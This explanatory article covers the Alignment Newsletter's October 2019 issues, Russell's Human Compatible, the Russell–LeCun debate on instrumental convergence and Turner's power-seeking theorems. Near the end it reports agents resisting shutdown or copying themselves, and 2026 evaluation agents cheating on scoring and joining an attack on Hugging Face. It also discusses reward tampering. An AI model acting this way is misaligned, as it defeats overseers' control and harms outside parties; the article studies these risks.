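# The Alignment Newsletter in October 2019: Human Compatible and the Russell–LeCun debate on instrumental convergence

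## The newsletter and the events of October 2019

The *Alignment Newsletter* was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people want. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in April 2018 and wrote most of it. Issues #68 to #71 came out between 14 and 30 October 2019. That month Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor of computer science, published *Human Compatible*, a book about why people might lose control of AI and how to prevent that. Alignment researchers were also reading a Facebook argument between Russell and Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, over whether a machine with a harmless goal might resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

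### How the newsletter worked

Shah (2018) described the *Alignment Newsletter* as a weekly publication with recent content relevant to AI alignment. An issue listed papers, blog posts and podcasts by topic, with the items Shah thought most important at the top as "highlights". A full entry had a summary of the work, tagged with the name of its writer, and then a separate paragraph judging the work, with a label such as "Rohin's opinion".

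In *Alignment Newsletter* #68, a contributor who signed as Cody summarised a paper by Logan Engstrom and colleagues on image classifiers that resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to a picture. Engstrom's group argued that such classifiers represent images in a human-like way. Cody liked the paper. Shah added a second opinion, accepting one sense of "human-like" but doubting another. The group had reported that adding a "stripes" feature to a picture of an animal put stripes on the animal and not on the background. When Shah tried the interactive version, a lot of the background got stripes too.

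Shah set opinions beside summaries because researchers write up ideas they already believe in. He reasoned that a reader who sees only their account will tend to overrate the work, and that an outsider's opinion partly corrects for this. He aimed for summaries more useful than a paper's own abstract, introduction and conclusion. Every summary also went into a public spreadsheet, and Shah suggested, half joking, that the spreadsheet was the real product and the weekly email its changelog. Many entries did not get a full summary and opinion. Some were only a title and link, and others sent the reader elsewhere.

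The first issue went to Shah and one test recipient. A year later, in April 2019, the list had 889 subscribers. This puzzled Shah, who estimated that the field had 100 to 200 technical and policy researchers and wrote for the technical ones. To see who the other subscribers were, he picked 25 from the list at random. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in catastrophic risks, only four belonged to the community that works on such risks, and he could not easily find another five. Shah also worried a little that a belief could spread simply because it appeared in a newsletter that nearly everyone in a small field reads, with each reader taking the others' agreement as further evidence. He decided the danger was slight, but it is still relevant when the newsletter gives a whole issue to one book.

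In a comment on issue #69, Rohin Shah referred to "a publication read by a thousand people". The *Alignment Newsletter* wiki page on the Effective Altruism Forum listed over 2,400 subscribers as of April 2021 and over 2,600 as of May 2022. The 2022 figure is probably slightly out of date, because editors first entered it for December 2021 and then changed only the date.

By autumn 2019 the newsletter had become too much work for one student and a few volunteers. That spring, Shah had been spending about 15 hours on each issue, even with two other writers contributing. On 28 September the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research centre where Shah worked, announced a reorganisation in *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Everyone who helped could now be paid. The newsletter had eight active summarisers and a formal application process for new ones,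 and Georg Arndt took over from Shah as publisher. Shah remained the main author. In the October issues, several contributors wrote summaries, and Shah often added his own opinion.

The newsletter lasted almost three more years. In 2022, after a gap of some months, Shah apologised in *Alignment Newsletter* #172, saying he had been busy and "a bit tired of writing it", and that he could not commit to a weekly schedule. Issue #173, the last on Shah's list, is dated 21 July 2022 in the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, an audio edition that Robert Miles recorded.

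### The people, and Shah's tie to Russell

Russell directed CHAI. Library Journal's review of *Human Compatible* introduced him as co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook, so his criticism of how the field builds its machines applied partly to his own teaching. LeCun had developed an early form of the convolutional neural network, which underlies much of modern image recognition. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. Tony Zador was a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York.

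Shah knew Russell's ideas from working with him. When he reviewed *Human Compatible* in #69, Shah was a graduate student at CHAI, the research centre that Russell headed and that had incubated the newsletter. He had begun his PhD on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs) and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important, according to the biography that accompanies his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment*. The description of a podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, lists Russell as one of the three professors Shah was working with.

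Shah later acknowledged the problem. When he joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, he told any readers who had been discounting his CHAI summaries for conflict of interest to start discounting his DeepMind ones. The tie is a reason to be careful with the praise in #69, but much less of a reason to distrust the criticism, and in his opinion on the book Shah chose to focus on where he disagreed. What he left out is harder to assess. He nearly included someone else's critical review of the book, but dropped it because he could not understand it. His best guess was that the reviewer thought superintelligence would never arrive, an objection he felt his readers had heard more than enough.

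### The calendar

The debate began before *Human Compatible* came out. On 26 September 2019, *Scientific American* published "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short opinion piece in which LeCun and Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. LeCun linked to it on Facebook, and Russell, Bengio, Zador and others debated it in the comments.

On 4 October, Ben Pace copied the debate thread to LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers who work on AI risk, as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wanted a good historical archive, so he tidied the formatting and some typos, and he offered to make changes for anyone he had quoted. The post ranks third by readers' votes among all that month's posts, with 221 points, in the October listing on GreaterWrong (2019), an alternative site for reading LessWrong. None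 of the newsletter's five October issues, #67 to #71, got more than 60 points.

*Human Compatible* went on sale on 8 October, and CHAI announced it the same day in *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019). Two days later, the alignment researcher Alex Turner posted some thoughts on the book to LessWrong. Shah later recommended the post as further reading.

Shah was then sending the newsletter out on Mondays. Issue #67 appeared on 7 October, according to GreaterWrong, and #68 followed on 14 October. Issue #68 opened with the first part of Turner's "Reframing Impact", a series of posts built on the idea that an event matters to an agent if it changes the agent's ability to get what it wants. Further down, under "Critiques", Shah listed Pace's copy of the Facebook thread. The entry said only "See Import AI", referring readers to a newsletter by Jack Clark. Shah gave no summary or opinion, so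 readers can't tell from the newsletter which side he thought had won.

He also promised a bonus issue on Russell's book for that week, and issue #69 came out late that week. It is timestamped 00:30 UTC on 19 October, which was still Friday evening in California. Shah wrote all of it himself, so he left off the usual "summarized by" tags. It opened with a long summary of *Human Compatible*, then covered several of the research papers behind the book. In the same issue he moved the newsletter to Wednesdays.

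The next two issues also came out on the new day, according to the dates on GreaterWrong. Issue #70, on 23 October, led with research on agents that help people who are still learning their own preferences. Issue #71, on 30 October, led with a way to remove an agent's incentive for reward tampering, in which the agent raises its measured reward by changing the reward process instead of doing the task.

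### Objectives, decision problems and instrumental convergence

Three ideas run through both the Facebook thread and the book, and a robot vacuum cleaner is enough to explain them.

The *objective*, or reward function, assigns a number to each outcome, and designers build the machine to maximise that number. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's designers give it one point for every dirty room it cleans and nothing for anything else.

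A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a mathematical model of the problem the machine then faces. It consists of states (where the robot is, which rooms are dirty, how much charge is left), actions (clean this room, go to the charger), the chances of moving from one state to another after each action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that those chances depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. To solve an MDP is to find a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, with the highest expected total reward. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the points the robot earns at each step, the best policy is the one that maximises

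E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Researchers often count later rewards for somewhat less than earlier ones, which does not matter here.

Now five rooms are dirty, and the battery has enough charge to clean only one. A full battery would be enough to clean all five, but nobody is home to carry the robot to its charger if it runs flat. If the robot starts cleaning at once, it earns one point and stops for good. If it recharges first, it earns five. Even if it has a one in ten chance of getting stuck on the way to the charger and cleaning nothing, recharging first earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points on average, compared with 1 for cleaning at once. The best policy is to recharge first, although the designers gave no points for having a charged battery.

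The same calculation applies to a lawnmower that earns a point for each strip of grass it cuts, or a delivery robot that earns one for each parcel. Their objectives are unrelated, but both have reason to go to the charger. *Instrumental convergence* is the general claim that very different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. These intermediate goals are "instrumental" because the agent pursues them as a means to something else. Russell and LeCun debated the case where a person unplugs the robot, which stops it from earning points just as a flat battery does.

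But this conclusion depends on the numbers. If only one dirty room is left, cleaning it immediately earns one point for certain, while going to the charger first earns an average of 0.9, so the robot should ignore its battery. The strength of an instrumental goal depends on the states, actions and probabilities involved, and part of the Facebook argument was about which of these are reasonable to assume.

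The idea was about a decade old by then. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers acted to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name and introduced it to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). Russell had a shorter version, that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, which he was using in interviews well before the Facebook thread.

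## The Facebook debate on instrumental convergence

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, LeCun and Zador argued against the common science fiction idea that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive and will end up ruling people. They said people tend to confuse intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance and have offspring. But intelligence, they argued, is only a means of reaching a goal, and does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Natural selection gave animals the goal of survival, as an instinct. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

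Their evidence came from other animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. LeCun and Zador concluded that the drive to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. That is a reasonable argument against expecting machines to seek power for its own sake, but a machine might protect itself for some other reason. Alex Turner later pointed out the same gap in the article's subtitle. Evolution may well produce a survival instinct, but that doesn't mean something that never evolved will lack one.

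### The coffee robot in numbers

In the comments, Elliot Olds objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because a shutdown would interfere with making money. Russell followed with a simpler case, which Ben Pace preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In it, a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the robot's best policy is to press the button, however small the risk of being switched off, without any hatred or survival instinct.

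Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, the human switches it off with probability e, and disabling the human always works and carries no penalty. The robot's expected reward is 1 − e if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it disables the human. Disabling the human therefore gives a higher expected reward for any e above 0, even one in a million.

LeCun's main answer was that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective, such as a penalty c for disabling the human. Zador's main answer was that attacking people is dangerous, because they may retaliate or build protector robots. The chance that this prevents the coffee from being delivered is r.

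| What the example includes | Leaving the human alone earns | Disabling the human earns | Disabling pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's version | 1 − e | 1 | e > 0 |
| A safeguard penalty | 1 − e | 1 − c | e > c |
| A risk of retaliation | 1 − e | 1 − r | e > r |
| Both | 1 − e | 1 − r − c | e > r + c |

If the human switches the robot off one time in a hundred, a penalty of 0.05 is enough to keep the human safe. But if the task is worth V instead of 1, the robot gains e × V by disabling the human, and the penalty has to be larger than that. A task worth 10 makes the gain 0.1, so a penalty of 0.05 is too small. Retaliation threatens the whole reward, so V cancels out and the robot still gains from disabling the human only if e > r. A more capable robot would presumably have less to fear from retaliation, though.

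So Russell was right on the narrow point that a machine can have a reason to disable a person without any instinct for survival or power. LeCun and Zador were right that this reason can disappear once disabling the person is penalized. The arithmetic doesn't show whether designers will foresee every harmful action that needs a penalty.

Zador thought Russell's example was unrealistic and questioned whether switching off the human was the best solution. Russell replied that it was the best solution to the problem as he had defined it, and compared the objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador said the problem was more like finding two numbers that add up to 4, and that the killer robot was like answering 642 and −638, which is correct but unlikely. He guessed that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are "close to a set of measure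 0", meaning that a scenario chosen at random would almost never be one of them.

That may be true of killing everyone, but Zador's alternative isn't much comfort. He wrote that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. In the coffee example, penalising only attacks on the human doesn't stop the robot from locking the kitchen door. If locking the door carries no penalty, the robot gains e again. Richard Mallah, another commenter, argued more generally that there are too many such caveats for anyone to add each one to the objective.

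### LeCun's five replies

When Bengio asked for a response to Russell, LeCun listed five reasons not to worry. He then wrote that he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build super-intelligent machines yet gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

LeCun's first reason was that the robot has no interest in survival once it has delivered the coffee, so anyone can then turn it off. This works for a task that ends, but not while the robot is still on its way. The task of Olds's stock trader has no end point. LeCun next replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended task without safeguard terms.

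LeCun added that competent designers would keep a way to add terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared, as education and laws do for people. This is probably the best of the five replies, because it doesn't require designers to foresee everything. But a robot that values only coffee will fetch less of it if someone changes what it values, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bengio came close to this point when he wrote that future AI systems might foil people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that equally powerful AI systems could set them.

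LeCun's other two replies were about stopping a dangerous machine by force. He argued that even the most intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a person is to a virus. He also argued that a second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, would win every time with similar computing resources, because "specialized machines always beat general ones". He gave no evidence that this is always true. Russell called Zador's version of the idea, the protector robots, "frankly terrifying". Bengio took the worry to be that these robots would have weapons and might be misaligned too. LeCun said he meant something more like police, with authority over AI systems but not people.

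LeCun compared the AI overseer to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, the neural network that learns to spot fakes produced by another. Bengio, who had helped invent these networks, replied that the discriminator tends to be biased and that training a network against a fixed one doesn't work. A commenter on LessWrong noted that alignment researchers were already studying versions of all five of LeCun's ideas and finding them harder than they sound.

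### Wrong objectives that people had already built

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that value alignment was a research challenge, but expected designers to treat it as part of the job. She asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied. Under what he called the standard model, engineers build machines to optimise a fixed, known objective, and he thought they often pick a bad one. His examples included social media systems that maximise clicks and, borrowing a comparison from Danny Hillis, fossil-fuel companies that maximise profit.

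LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the debate. Russell thought this proved his point. He argued that Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, and that the company had put it into a system connected to billions of people without anyone there having to be stupid. LeCun found the story unremarkable because bad side effects had appeared and people had taken measures to correct them.

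Both descriptions fit. Facebook's history is good evidence that capable engineers deploy harmful objectives by accident, and some evidence that they can replace those objectives later. But Facebook's software had no way to resist the replacement, so the case doesn't show what would happen with a machine that could resist.

Russell used his other example to answer a stronger claim by LeCun, that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell wrote that nobody created the corporation in order to change the climate, yet fossil-fuel companies had started planning for global warming five decades earlier and had outmanoeuvred the rest of humanity. This is a fair counterexample if climate change is an existential threat. Russell attributed that view to "many" and hedged it as "near-existential". The example is weaker evidence about machines, because companies consist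 of people and governments could have regulated them. LeCun said that shaping the behaviour of companies was a problem of law, economics and ethics, and that the problems Russell described had nothing to do with AI as such.

Partway through, Bengio suggested that the disagreement was about whether people can handle value misalignment. He thought LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing it, while Russell was not. The figure was Bengio's own illustration. With nearly eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone means about eight million expected deaths, so someone could accept that probability and still want more research. Bengio also raised a danger that had received little attention in the thread, which was that a single foolish or greedy person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one.

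Near the end, LeCun listed points he thought they might agree on. Because nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, he wrote, objectives must be updatable, and people must update them whenever bad effects emerge. He added that there should be an easy way to train minor parts of an objective through interaction, much as adults teach children. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people somehow could not modify. Bengio replied that stronger agents can exploit a flawed objective more easily and do more damage when they do, which leaves less time to react.

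LeCun also doubted that the discussion was timely. He wrote that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their task without regard to the objective. He thought that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels".

### What Import AI and Shah made of it

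Issue #68 referred readers to Import AI for the debate. A week earlier, *Import AI 167* (Clark, 2019) had included a short account by Matthew van der Merwe, who wrote that newsletter's policy section. Van der Merwe summarised Russell as saying that a drive to dominate will emerge as an instrumental goal "for whatever objective we specify". This claim is too strong if the objective can include a large enough penalty, as the coffee example shows.

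Van der Merwe sided mostly with Russell. He wrote that a more sensible and coordinated humanity would not build anything so dangerous. But he thought companies and governments would probably be the ones building advanced AI, and LeCun himself had pointed out how often they act against people's interests. Since value alignment might be very difficult, Van der Merwe wanted researchers to start on it right away.

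In issue #68, from around the same time, Shah discussed attainable utility, Turner's term for how well an agent can expect to achieve what it wants. He was not commenting on the debate, but his opinion bears on the question. Some events change attainable utility only for certain agents. For example, a new church matters more to Christians than to other people. Getting money matters to almost any agent that knows what money is, so Turner called its impact objective. Shah compared objective impact to convergent instrumental subgoals. He thought it plausible that designers could penalise mainly this kind of impact without first specifying human values, and that this might be enough to avoid catastrophes.

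Such a penalty would be a version of LeCun's safeguard term that doesn't need a list of forbidden actions. It would penalize the robot for disabling the human or locking the door, because both actions give the robot more control. However, Shah thought it would also rule out using AI for big, ambitious tasks. He had earlier been pessimistic about such penalties because it is hard to design one that is independent of human values, prevents catastrophes and still leaves the AI useful.

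Shah gave his overall estimate of the danger in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview held on 6 August and published on 31 October. He estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by acting against people, even with no extra intervention from longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. He called the number extremely rough and gave it before adjusting for other researchers' views.

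Shah gave the most weight to a reason much like LeCun's. He expected AI to improve gradually, so systems would fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically, and he expected researchers to fix the underlying problems instead of patching over them. As an example, he cited the large amount of research on fairness that followed the discovery of unfair AI systems. He also expected more powerful systems to be easier to understand, because they would use concepts that people use.

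Shah's third reason was that he doubted the standard picture of an AI as an objective plus a general intelligence that pursues it. He said that training gives a neural network rules of thumb that tend to earn reward, and the network then follows them. LeCun had made a similar point about systems that carry out a task without regard to the objective. If they are right, the coffee robot is a poor model of a trained system, though Shah admitted he didn't know whether this made such systems safer. And a 10% chance of extinction is a hundred times the risk that Bengio imagined LeCun accepting.

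### Turner's theorem

Turner was trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists when the Facebook argument began, and he wished he had been months further along. He later reviewed the archived thread when LessWrong readers were choosing the best posts of 2019, and recommended leaving it out. He wrote that the debate was "really, really confused" because nobody had defined the terms. He thought the participants should have fixed a task environment and a set of beliefs about the agent's likely objective, then debated the probability that seeking power is optimal. But he credited LeCun and Zador with one good question, which was why an AI's objective must reward seeking power when people choose that objective.

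Shah summarised the first version of Turner's results in issue #78, at Christmas 2019. He warned that optimal agents do not always seek power, even in theory. For example, a student choosing between college and a gap year has more power in Turner's sense after choosing the gap year, because it leaves every career open, including a few that don't need a degree. But a student who already knows which career they want will almost always do best by going straight to college. Shah liked the definitions but expected practical complications from the choice of possible objectives, the structure of the environment, and the fact that real AI systems won't be perfectly optimal.

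The full paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which Shah co-authored, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures power by averaging how well an agent could do from a given state across many reward functions. It then examines what optimal policies do under most reward functions, making "most" precise by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states.

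For example, suppose a robot will end up permanently shut down, in the kitchen, in the hall or in the study, and its only goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these outcomes, and only six put the highest reward on shutdown. In the other 18, the best policy avoids shutdown, even if the robot has no instinct to do so. With a hundred possible outcomes, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the assignments.

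Turner and colleagues proved the general result for a broad class of MDPs in which shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual score. The result is a good answer to Zador's guess about measure zero, at least if the question is whether agents would avoid shutdown, not whether they would kill everyone.

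The theorem is a much weaker answer to LeCun. It counts every shuffling of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose a reward function on purpose. Turner and colleagues concede this, but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't reward bad power-seeking. The proofs also cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and did not formally show when seeking power takes power away from people.

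*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but argues that the claim may not predict much, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines whether theorems like Turner's support the further claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

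### Agents that resisted or broke bounds

Since 2019, researchers have been able to observe how AI agents behave, and the evidence on shutdown is suggestive but depends heavily on the set-up. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) sceptically examined a test in which a chatbot acted to avoid being shut down. The researchers had told it to advance renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They also gave it a company email explaining that the shutdown would end that work and describing how it might copy itself to another server. Geoffrey Hinton had taken the result to mean that such systems want to survive as people do. When the magazine asked him about a survival instinct, he answered with an argument about subgoals, much like Russell's. The test's designers came close to recreating the coffee example on purpose, so we learn little from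 the test about how often the behaviour would arise without such instructions.

The events of July 2026 are harder to dismiss because nobody had set them up as a test of this. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began communicating, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could cheat on it. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation added that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

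The attack fits Russell's side of the argument fairly well, because agents took a harmful action to get a passing score, with no sign that they needed a drive to dominate. It doesn't fit the coffee robot example perfectly, since some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Shah expected smaller failures like this to come first, and his optimism depends on developers now fixing the cause.

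LeCun, who has left Meta (formerly Facebook) and founded AMI Labs, blames rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. METR's findings support him in that the isolation did fail, but a leak doesn't explain why the agents used it to attack another company. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he isn't worried about extinction. In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI improves too gradually for a dominating machine to appear suddenly. He added that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, as Park (2026) reported in a Korean article, *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*.

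Bengio, by contrast, has become more worried. In the Facebook thread he said he was not afraid of research challenges and thought it reasonable to expect that people would learn to handle misalignment. By late 2026 CBS News had run the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, and he was worried that society wasn't ready for what was coming.

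## Human Compatible and Shah's review of it

Shah wrote the summary in issue #69 for readers who already knew the field, so he rearranged the book's material and left out many arguments Russell meant for newcomers. He started with how Russell expected AI to develop.

### The argument of the book

Russell thought algorithms were holding AI back more than hardware, whereas some forecasters base their estimates on when computers will match the computing power of a human brain. He expected superhuman AI to need several conceptual breakthroughs, including a real understanding of language and common sense, and a way for machines to build on earlier learning as human cultures do. Machines would also need to learn how to group small actions into larger ones and how to decide what to think about next. He didn't know how long these breakthroughs would take, or whether more would be needed afterwards.

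Russell then estimated what success would be worth. As a lower bound, he supposed that AI did no more than automate almost all existing work, cheaply enough to give everyone the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile. World GDP would rise nearly tenfold, which he valued at $13.5 quadrillion using a discount rate of 5% a year. The figure matches a starting world GDP of about $75 trillion a year. A tenfold rise adds $675 trillion a year, and a permanent income of that size is worth 675 ÷ 0.05 = 13,500 trillion dollars. This assumes the extra income starts at once and never stops, so the number is better as a measure of the incentive than as a forecast.

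In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell said that an MRI machine is expensive because someone has to pay the engineers who design it, the workers who assemble it and the miners who dig up the metal. If machines did all of that work, he said, goods would become almost as cheap to copy as a digital newspaper, and people would have less reason to fight over them.

Even AI that does what its owner wants could cause trouble, through surveillance, autonomous weapons or blackmail. Russell also worried about enfeeblement. He estimated that about 100 billion people have each spent some ten years learning what earlier generations knew, a total of a trillion person-years of effort to keep civilisation going. If machines hold the knowledge instead, people may stop learning it, which he thought would be practically impossible to reverse.

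All this assumes that people can control AI. Gorillas now depend on the whims of a more intelligent species, and Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can avoid the same position once machines are much more intelligent than humans. Humans have the advantage of designing the machines, but Russell thought they were using a bad design, the standard model of optimising a fixed objective. He told the Future of Life Institute that several disciplines have "the same bug": control theorists minimise a cost, statisticians minimise an expected loss and economists maximise utility or profit.

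The problem is that people are bad at writing down what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and daughter turned to gold. A machine with a similarly misstated objective would have a reason to resist if people tried to switch it off, as Russell had told LeCun.

Russell's example of harm already happening was social media. An algorithm that maximises clicks can show people what they like, but it can also change what they like. Russell argued that people with extreme views click more predictably, so an algorithm can get more clicks by pushing users towards extremes. This is a sound argument that maximising clicks favours radicalising people, but weaker evidence that real algorithms did so. Russell said only that they "seem to have figured out" how to do this, and Rob Wiblin, who retold the example on the 80,000 Hours podcast, conceded that nobody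 could be sure how much damage they had done.

Russell proposed three principles for a different kind of machine:

1. The machine's sole aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, it doesn't know for certain what they are.
3. What it learns about them comes ultimately from what people do.

Under these principles, an instruction is only evidence about what someone wants. If a passenger asks a self-driving car to go to the airport and then hears that their child is in the emergency room, they probably no longer want to go to the airport. A car built on the standard model has no incentive to respond to this change. A car designed to be uncertain about what the passenger wants has an incentive to check with the passenger and to let the passenger switch it off. Shah covered the mathematics in the same issue, in his summaries of papers on assistance games.

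Russell thought it was impossible to find the right values and install them in a machine, partly because people don't fully know their own preferences. For example, he had never tried durian, which some people love and others find disgusting, so he didn't know whether he would like it. He later told Noema, for *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knew in alignment believed in a single universal set of values to put into a machine.

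In a passage reproduced in Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, Russell admitted that people often asked why he thought the field could change direction. He was counting on commercial pressure, because machines that learn preferences are more useful. Shah said he would pay a lot for an assistant that learned when he liked to have meetings and scheduled them by itself.

### Learning what people want

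The third principle is hard to apply because people aren't perfectly rational. Lee Sedol, a Go champion, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. A machine that assumed Lee was perfectly rational would infer that he wanted to lose, because he made losing moves. It has to account for his inability to calculate the winning ones.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, had argued that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences without assumptions about how rational the person is. In Russell's extreme example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov might have wanted to lose every game but been so irrational that he kept playing the best move he could find. Russell proposed assuming minimal rationality, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Under that assumption, someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. A machine can learn from such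 easy cases before moving on to harder ones.

Even a rational person considers very few of their options. While writing the summary, Shah wasn't thinking about becoming a fireman, and a machine shouldn't infer that he had considered and rejected the idea. He was writing as part of a plan to publish a newsletter, which was part of larger plans. Similarly, people usually ask for coffee because they believe there is some nearby, so a robot at a desert petrol station with no coffee should offer tea rather than travel 250 miles to the next town.

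Preferences also change, and the self that lives through an experience may disagree with the self that remembers it. Shah suggested that a machine might learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about how their other preferences should change. This matters because, as the social media example shows, a machine that is free to change what people want could make their preferences easier to satisfy.

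Russell described problems that arise when more than one person is involved, but he had no solution. If everyone has a loyal AI, selfish people benefit most, because their machines can use plans that a considerate person would forbid. For example, if Harriet is going to be late to meet Ivan, her AI might make Ivan even later. Lawmakers could ban such tricks, but a superintelligent machine would probably find legal ones that are just as antisocial. Nobody would buy a machine that cared equally about everyone, because it would leave its owner to help people in Somalia who need it more. Russell called this the "Somalia problem".

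Because so much of this concerns people, Russell wrote partly for psychologists, economists and philosophers, whose help he wanted. He also wanted to explain AI to the general public and persuade AI researchers to abandon the standard model. He told the Future of Life Institute that, unlike Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, his book explains how AI works and proposes a solution to one of the main ways AI could fail. He said *Superintelligence* was so convincing about what could go wrong that "you almost despair".

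### Shah's disagreements

Shah enjoyed the book and agreed with much of it, especially the move away from the standard model. He disagreed most with Russell about how people would build powerful AI. He could imagine it coming from learning alone, without the breakthroughs Russell described, and thought this was the implicit belief behind the research at OpenAI and DeepMind.

In a comment under the post, he explained what he meant using a made-up model of AI. The book had inspired the model, but he didn't attribute it to Russell. The AI in this model has explicit beliefs and plans. People write separate algorithms for causal reasoning and planning, and can inspect the inputs and outputs of each. Deep learning only supplies low-level inputs, as eyesight does for a person, and nobody worries that their eyesight will take over. Designers would still have to give the AI the right goal and make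 sure it didn't rule out the truth about what people want, but they wouldn't have to worry that training had given it some other goal.

Commenters quoted two passages of the book that fit this picture. One outlined the kind of theorem Russell hoped someone would eventually prove. It would show that a machine made of known components, connected in a known way, with known learning algorithms, will very probably do almost as much good for people as any equally powerful machine could. The other was, to the commenter's regret, the book's only paragraph on black boxes, machines whose workings nobody understands. Russell wrote that "we would be toast" if the task were to take a highly intelligent black box and work out how to control it. He called methods guaranteed to produce black boxes, such as copying a brain electronically, obviously a bad idea. That may be good advice, but it doesn't help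 if companies build black boxes anyway.

In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) explained that AI engineers used to assemble systems from parts they understood. Now they mostly train one large network from end to end, through quintillions of small adjustments, and can't explain how the result works. AlphaGo was somewhere in between, because its programmers wrote the search through possible moves and used trained networks to guide it. AlphaGo is fairly close to Shah's imaginary machine, but ChatGPT is much further from it. ChatGPT's developers trained a network to predict the next word, then trained it on sample conversations, and finally on people's rankings of its answers.

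The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 are still trained networks. Developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning on long tasks, and ordinary software that gives the network tools and memory, but the network makes the plans. It often writes out its reasoning in readable form, but it can also reason without writing it down. So Shah's first disagreement has held up well. Large-scale learning produced the command of language that Russell thought would need a conceptual breakthrough, and much of the planning too. Some of the ideas behind these networks may count as breakthroughs, but they didn't produce the known components that Russell's theorem starts from.

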